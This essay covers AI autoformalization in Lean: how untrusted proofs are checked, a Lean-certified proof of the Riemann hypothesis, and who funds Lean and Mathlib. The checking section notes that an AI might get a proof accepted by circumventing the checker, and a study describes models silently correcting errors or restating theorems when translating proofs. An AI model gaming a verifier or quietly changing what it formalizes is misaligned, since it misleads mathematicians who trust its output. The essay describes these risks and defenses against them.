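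A reader can spot the conflicting conditions here in seconds, but in a large project they might be in definitions thousands of lines apart. One useful test is to prove in Lean that at least one example satisfies all the hypotheses. Tsoukalas and colleagues used a related test for their OEIS conjectures, requiring the agent to prove that each formal definition produced the first few terms of the right sequence.

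Tests like these can't establish what a mathematician meant. Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent correctly proved a version of a problem by Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search later suggested a counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that the counterexample was valid.

### Checking code that nobody has read

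The Lean Language Reference recommends different checks for honest and malicious proofs, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. Lean code can run arbitrary programs while it compiles, and an AI trying to get a proof accepted might find a way around the check instead of a proof, even if it intends no harm.

For such code, the manual recommends Comparator. A person first writes the intended statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox, where it can't damage the rest of the computer, and exports it as plain data. It then checks that the submission proves exactly the trusted statement, and replays the proof through Lean's kernel or an independent checker, or both. Users must still trust a few things, including the sandbox and Comparator itself, but most importantly the statement in the trusted file.

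Somebody therefore has to read the formal statement. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean even if they never write any. They practiced with a game in which an AI translated a theorem twice, once correctly and once with a subtle error, and they had to find the error. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), Mitchell Taylor estimates that about ten hours of classes were enough for him to check later that AI had formalized his papers correctly. Learning to write Lean proofs takes much longer, though his papers could presumably draw on definitions he already knew well.

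OpenAI's October release shows why it matters to read the Lean statement even when nobody has made a mistake. Of the theorems, 290 came with Lean code, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. Buzzard had no particular reason to expect the rest of the code to fail, but as of mid-November nobody had yet tested it systematically.

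### When the translation is better than the original

People also want to use Lean to find mistakes in proofs written in ordinary language. This works only if the AI keeps the mistakes when it translates the proof into Lean. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested seven models by making small changes to proofs of competition and textbook problems. For example, if a proof went from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, they would change the 14 to 16 and see which number appeared in the Lean version.

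Most models restored the original 14. When Gui and colleagues changed a number or symbol in a proof, five of the seven models kept the change in an average of only 6.3% of classifiable outputs. The other two, ProofBridge and ProofFlow, which were built specifically to translate proofs, kept it in 41.8% and 26.1%. When the researchers deleted the justification for a step, the models usually supplied their own.

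If an AI fixes an error while translating a proof into Lean, the translation can still prove the theorem, but it doesn't show that the original argument was right. It also hides the error, which a referee would want to know about. This matters if other mathematicians plan to reuse the argument, or if a later paper depends on a step that the AI replaced without saying so.

Changes to the theorem itself were more likely to survive, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still restored the original statement in roughly three quarters or more of the classifiable cases. Restoring the statement is more worrying because the resulting Lean code proves a different theorem from the one the model was given.

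The results may not carry over to the best current systems. Most of the models were small, the problems were easy and often familiar, and the prompts asked for Lean code that compiles, which encouraged the models to fix mistakes. An AI did most of the classifying, although manual checks largely agreed with it. The safest conclusion is that a Lean proof supports the formal theorem, and that anyone vouching for the written proof needs to compare it with the Lean proof.

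### The Riemann hypothesis

The biggest test so far came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Claude's attempts at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge did not share.

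Nobody could have refereed this in the usual way, but the Lean code could be checked the same day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT posted the results as they came in, in Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*:

| Check on 20 November | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors | 16:43 |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | All accepted | About 18:17 |
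| Check the exported proof with nanoda, written in Rust | Accepted | 19:05 |
| Check the exported proof with con-leche | Accepted | 21:19 |
| Compare the theorems with the trusted statements | All five matched | 21:19 |
| Check every file with lean4lean | All accepted | About 21:55 |

The five theorems included a generalization of the Riemann hypothesis to a larger family of functions and depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. By the next afternoon, dozens of people had compiled the code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. The joint statement applied four criteria that Buzzard had published nine days earlier: the formal statement is right, the code compiles, it proves that statement, and the proof is valid. Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept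 a false proof if set theory is consistent.

Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo both ran their checks with Claude Code, so a version of the AI that found the proof also helped to check it. But the verdicts came from the checkers, not from Claude. Both mathematicians published their results in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and many people independently did.

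The Riemann hypothesis is also a favorable case because it is easy to state, and Mathlib already contained a definition that experts had vetted. Under that definition, if the zeta function is zero at s, then s has real part 1/2, unless s is one of the known zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on. The definition also excludes s = 1, where the zeta function has no ordinary value but Lean requires one. Nobody had to read any of the 17 million lines to know what they proved. If the AI had written the definitions itself, someone would have had to read at least those.

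Understanding the proof took longer. On 22 November, Rubinstein posted a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the guide reduces the problem to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Three days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to make the Lean proof more than 200 times shorter. Six checkers accepted the new version, but it is still about 76,000 lines of code. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that the proof at that point still lacked a complete human explanation and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for such a proof.

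### Correctness and understanding

Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, and they can't learn that from a Lean check. Alpöge acknowledged presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. Lance Fortnow observed on the blog Computational Complexity that researchers had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, claiming a theorem before writing it up so that others can follow it. If they get credit for the Lean proof, they have less reason to explain the theorem.

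Seewoo Lee, who worked on the sphere-packing formalization, argues in *(auto)formalization, but why* (2026) that formalizing a proof can deepen understanding. One part of Maryna Viazovska's original proof depended on technical results that would have taken a long time to formalize, so the team looked for and found a more direct argument. Formal proofs also make it easier to see what happens when an assumption changes. After Tao and others formalized a result with a bound of 2K¹², another mathematician improved the exponent to 11, and the existing code made the improvement fairly easy to formalize.

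Lee's first example depends on formalization being hard. The team found a better argument because formalizing the original would have taken too much work, and an AI that can write millions of lines has no such reason to look for one. Taylor accepts this difference. He thinks careful formalization by people gives perhaps the deepest understanding of a theorem, and he uses AI formalization mainly to check quickly that a result is correct. In a paper of more than 100 pages, he can have AI verify one part before he builds the next on it, which lets him take more risks. With a Lean check, he spends less time worrying about whether the proof is right and more time on what it means.

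## Who maintains Lean and Mathlib, and what should governments fund?

Anyone who trusts a Lean proof also trusts the people who fix faults in the kernel and keep Mathlib's definitions correct. A small nonprofit, the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), develops the language. Mathlib has its own maintainers, and many of its contributors and reviewers are volunteers. AI companies, private donors and governments all have an interest in this work, but may want to pay for different things.

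### The Lean FRO

Leonardo de Moura and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO in the summer of 2023 under Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up organizations to build scientific tools. The Lean FRO said in a presentation that it had 19 members and that it must support itself and become the Lean Foundation by August 2028. If expMath's 36 months run from its kickoff in March 2026, DARPA's teams will still be using Lean then.

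Lean FRO's *About* page lists the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Richard Merkin Foundation, Simons Foundation International and Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, among its supporters. Companies that use Lean have started to contribute too. Harmonic announced a gift in February 2026 in *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO*. In July, Amazon made the largest single donation in the organization's history, presumably more than the $5 million Gerko gave a year earlier. Amazon wants to make mathematical proof accessible to every software developer, according to Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*. De Moura works for Amazon Web Services.

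The Lean FRO now plans only six months ahead because the field is changing so fast. In its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027, it aims to make independent checking routine for all users. A new command, `lake check`, will export a project and recheck it with the official kernel or another checker the user chooses. Lean will also include Comparator, the tool for judging code from an untrusted source.

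AI agents are now major users of Lean's automated tactics, so the Lean FRO wants those tactics to fail quickly and report the reason. It also plans to turn its preview of lean-beam, the software agents use to work with Lean, into a finished product. Users keep asking for a debugger, but the FRO won't build one for now because agents are already good at finding bugs.

Mathlib may benefit most from the work on speed. When someone applies a general theorem about fields to the real numbers, Lean has to find the fact that the real numbers form a field. Lean runs searches like this constantly, and a prototype that stores the results already saves significant time across Mathlib. The Lean FRO is also developing Verso, which produces web pages and PDFs from a single source that combines text with Lean code. Verso could make a formal proof easier to read alongside its explanation, which someone still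 has to write.

### Reviewing code for Mathlib

Contributors propose changes to Mathlib through pull requests, which other people can inspect and discuss. Lean checks the proofs, so reviewers can concentrate on questions it can't settle, such as whether a definition is the right one or whether the library already has a more general version of the theorem. A maintainer has to accept the change before it becomes part of Mathlib.

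Several tools reduce the work. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes linters, which are programs that point out common mistakes directly to the contributor, and a deprecation system that helps other projects adapt when Mathlib changes. Mathlib's public dashboard sorts the waiting pull requests and has a separate page for maintainers with little time.

Mathlib is growing faster than its group of maintainers. In *Growing mathlib*, Rothgang counted 230,000 theorems and 26 maintainers. By August 2026, the library had 285,000 theorems, almost a quarter more, but only 28 maintainers.

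In July 2025 Gerko gave $10 million, split equally between Lean and Mathlib, to relieve some of this pressure. According to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, the Lean FRO's half was for making Lean easier to use and connecting it better with ordinary mathematical writing. The other half was for broadening Mathlib and created the Mathlib Initiative. Oliver Nash described it as "a group of people whose job it is to support Mathlib" in Massot (2025), *Mathlib initiative announcement discussion*, a Lean community forum thread.

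The Initiative's staff help with reviews, but the maintainers still decide what goes into Mathlib. In the same thread, Chris Hughes worried that outsiders would miss this distinction, because the Initiative would be the only legal entity with Mathlib in its name.

The Mathlib Initiative's *Roadmap* describes the review queue as the main constraint on Mathlib's growth, with about 300 pull requests waiting. For its first year, the Initiative aimed to have 90% of review rounds answered within a week by September 2026. It set that target before AI had written millions of lines of Lean in days.

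AI greatly reduces the work of writing code, but not the work people do to review it. In *Formalize everything, now!* (2026), Justin Asher, who built a search tool for Lean, says Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines after seven years' work. That is an average of roughly 1,000 lines a day. The agents that formalized Fermat's last theorem wrote about a million a day, excluding boilerplate. Nobody expects Mathlib's reviewers to read all of that code, but 1% of it would equal more than four months of Mathlib's average growth.

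One possible answer is to let AI do the reviewing too. In Tau Ceti, a library that the Lean FRO launched in July 2026, mathematicians choose the targets and AI agents write the proofs. Other AIs judge every pull request against published criteria before it is merged. Current targets include partial differential equations, one of expMath's three fields. Tau Ceti builds on Mathlib but is separate from it, so a bad decision by an AI reviewer does not affect Mathlib. The main risk is that the AI reviewers share the AI authors' blind spots, especially about which definitions will be useful later.

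### Should AI formalize everything now?

Asher endorses a proposal by the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project. The project would create one public, open-source library of all known mathematics, with each concept defined once and each formal statement linked to its informal original. Lichtman compares it to the Human Genome Project. According to Asher, Lichtman estimates that the library would take about 10 billion lines of Lean.

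Asher's best argument is that separate projects keep formalizing the same foundations. In May 2026 OpenAI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The proof is short, but it uses class field theory, an advanced part of number theory that Mathlib lacked. A formalization that assumed two results from that theory took about 33,000 lines, while a complete one took 1.2 million. Most of that work would have been unnecessary if the theory had been in a shared library.

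AutoformBench supports this argument. Arnal and colleagues concluded that missing definitions and lemmas are the main obstacle for AI. If they are right, every reusable definition would help later AI systems as well as mathematicians.

Asher also recognizes that Lean isn't ready for a library of this size. The Fermat project takes about five and a half hours to compile on a 96-core machine. At the same rate, 10 billion lines would take the machine almost six months.

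In October, seven prominent Lean users, including Avigad and Buzzard, responded to calls of this kind in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026). They share the aim but warn that "a lousy formalization of existing results is worse than no formalization at all". They argue that a formal version of a theorem nobody seriously doubts is valuable only if people can use it to do more mathematics. An unused library would waste millions of dollars, and they fear it would also discourage good research and make a later attempt difficult or impossible.

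Avigad and colleagues are not asking for a long delay. Alonso (2026) reviews their post in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* and reports their estimate that most of mathematics could be formalized within three years, perhaps sooner. Like Asher, they want open code and no duplication. They differ from Asher mainly over how much quality control has to come first. They want contributors to set standards at the start because they consider it counterproductive to accept bad code and plan to fix it later.

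Their main example is the sphere-packing project. A team of mathematicians was still formalizing the 8-dimensional case when Math, Inc.'s Gauss finished it. Avigad and colleagues accuse the company of trying to "hijack" the project, whereas The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* describes a collaboration between mathematicians and Gauss. The original team kept working on a version fit for reuse. They found that cleaning up the AI's code wasn't worth the effort, so they discarded it and redid the work with plenty of help from AI.

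Sidharth Hariharan of Carnegie Mellon, whose GitHub account hosts the project, calls this later stage "canonising" a verification in Hariharan (2026), *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*. A toy example shows why it can mean starting again:

```lean
theorem one_off (a b : ℕ) (h : a ≤ b) : a + 8 ≤ b + 8 := by omega

theorem reusable (a b c : ℕ) (h : a ≤ b) : a + c ≤ b + c := by omega
```

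Both theorems are correct, and either would work in a proof that only adds 8. But the first doesn't help someone who needs to add 24. Mathlib states this fact even more generally, so it also covers integers and real numbers. In a real project, the choice of how general to be affects definitions as well as theorems. Thousands of later proofs may depend on a definition that is too narrow, and changing it can break them all. Asher found the same problem in the Fermat code, which proves background results only in the special cases it needs.

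One-off code is still useful when someone needs to know whether a result is true. Liehr and colleagues wrote their guide for mathematicians who want to verify their own papers, and they treat building a library as a separate task with its own advice. Avigad and colleagues accept that a Lean check mattered for OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, because the written proof was mostly incomprehensible.

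The sphere-packing case shows that a correct formalization can have little value as a library. It is weaker evidence that such code does lasting harm, since the team threw it away and carried on. Buzzard also continued his Fermat project after Anthropic's announcement. The harm would be more serious if many other projects had built on bad definitions, or if funders decided that a field was finished because AI had formalized it once.

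Avigad and colleagues want more resources for Tau Ceti and for Formal Frontier, a project in which AI agents turn mathematical texts into formal libraries. Formal Frontier had published 41 libraries by October 2026, according to Alonso. Avigad's group also proposes roadmaps and a nonprofit platform on which mathematicians control the tools. One of the group's seven members, Kim Morrison, works for the Lean FRO, which runs Tau Ceti, so the group is partly recommending its members' own work.

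Filippo Nuccio, a Mathlib maintainer speaking only for himself, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026) that formalizing improves mathematicians' understanding and that the resulting code records it. If he is right, even a well-organized library written entirely by AI could leave mathematicians without some of what they learn by writing one.

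### What public money could pay for

expMath pays for new AI methods and for testing them, and neither of its technical areas covers library upkeep. DARPA's contract with UCLA alone is worth $5 million, as much as Gerko gave to Mathlib. The teams may well produce code that Mathlib can use, but the program's numerical targets do not reward them for getting it through review.

In 2025 Shafto, expMath's program manager, proposed a much larger project that would have paid for a library directly. *The Infinity Project* asked the US government for $112.5 million over five years to formalize all of mathematics. Mathematics institutes would compete for the money and lead teams from universities, industry and society. Experts would translate statements into Lean by hand to provide data for training AI to do the rest. Shafto described expMath as less ambitious because it concentrates on AI methods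 for abstraction.

Over five years, $45 million would go to staff, $25 million to community grants, $20 million to AI services and $22.5 million to overhead. Shafto wanted some money to sustain the work afterward, but his budget has no separate line for it.

AI has changed what this budget could buy. The Poincaré team spent about $25,000 on AI subscriptions and servers, so $20 million would cover 800 projects of that size. As a rough comparison, 800 projects of 3.2 million lines each would produce about 2.6 billion lines, roughly a quarter of Lichtman's estimate for all of mathematics. But the budget includes salaries for only six mathematicians, who couldn't review that much code.

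Shafto gave two reasons why industry was unlikely to do the work. The first was that mathematics has no direct commercial value. Investors seem to disagree, at least about AI that does mathematics. Asher notes that the start-up Axiom raised $200 million in March 2026, well over the Infinity Project's budget. In November the company released a 16-million-line formalization of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom Math's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* calls it the largest integrated, reusable library of formal mathematics ever built, though a better test of reusability will be whether people outside the company build on it. Its theorems carry the same permanent tags as the original text, which should make them easier to find and compare.

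Shafto's second reason, that the work needs experts from across mathematics and an organizer they trust, has held up better. Companies can now produce formal mathematics quickly, but the sphere-packing dispute shows how easily they can lose the goodwill of the people who would use it. They also have less reason to maintain a library once they have announced it. Amazon's gift is an exception because it supports shared tools, though it went to the Lean FRO and not to Mathlib. The Mathlib Initiative's home page names only one donor, Gerko.

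Governments could therefore do more good by paying for review and maintenance than by paying for more lines of Lean. Shafto's budget allows $250,000 a year for a mathematician. At that rate, before benefits and overhead, the $25 million he set aside for grants would pay for 20 full-time reviewers for five years. Mathlib has only 28 maintainers.

Some public money already goes to people and institutions. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics (ICARM). Kevin Buzzard, Floris van Doorn and Alex Kontorovich welcomed the news in a forum thread (Ballard, 2025). Jeremy Avigad, whom Patrick Massot credited with making the institute happen, called the NSF's program directors "heroic in finding a way to make this work". These are a few enthusiastic colleagues, several of whom know the organizers well, and nobody in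 the thread discussed expMath or military funding.

In Britain, the first aim of Buzzard's grant for Fermat's last theorem was to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s, according to Asher. AI has since formalized a complete proof, but the grant still has a purpose because Buzzard is formalizing a more modern proof, with definitions that other number theorists should be able to use.

Mathematicians also want a say in the goals of public programs. In *Who Will Lead Mathematical AI?* (2026), Helmut Hofer, an emeritus professor at the Institute for Advanced Study, speculates that officials who expect AI to do the mathematics may invite mathematicians only after making the important decisions. He was writing about the US Department of Energy, not DARPA. expMath has many mathematicians on its teams, but DARPA set the goals and numerical targets before choosing the teams.

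Private funders have been prominent in these discussions. At a July 2026 meeting on formalization, the panel on resources had speakers from Renaissance Philanthropy, Axiom, the Simons Foundation and XTX Markets, but none from a government agency, according to the agenda for the National Academies' *Organizing Mathematical Knowledge in the Age of AI and Formalization* (2026).

A summit at Harvard in October brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that subject experts guide how reusable formal libraries are built and maintained. It also calls for lasting partnerships, guided by mathematicians, between universities, companies and government agencies.

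The participants want mathematics departments to give credit for formalization and for maintaining open projects when they hire and promote. This could matter as much as new grants, and departments could do it without government funding. Departments have long judged candidates mainly by their theorems, and a young mathematician who spends a year reviewing other people's code for Mathlib may have no new theorems to show for it.
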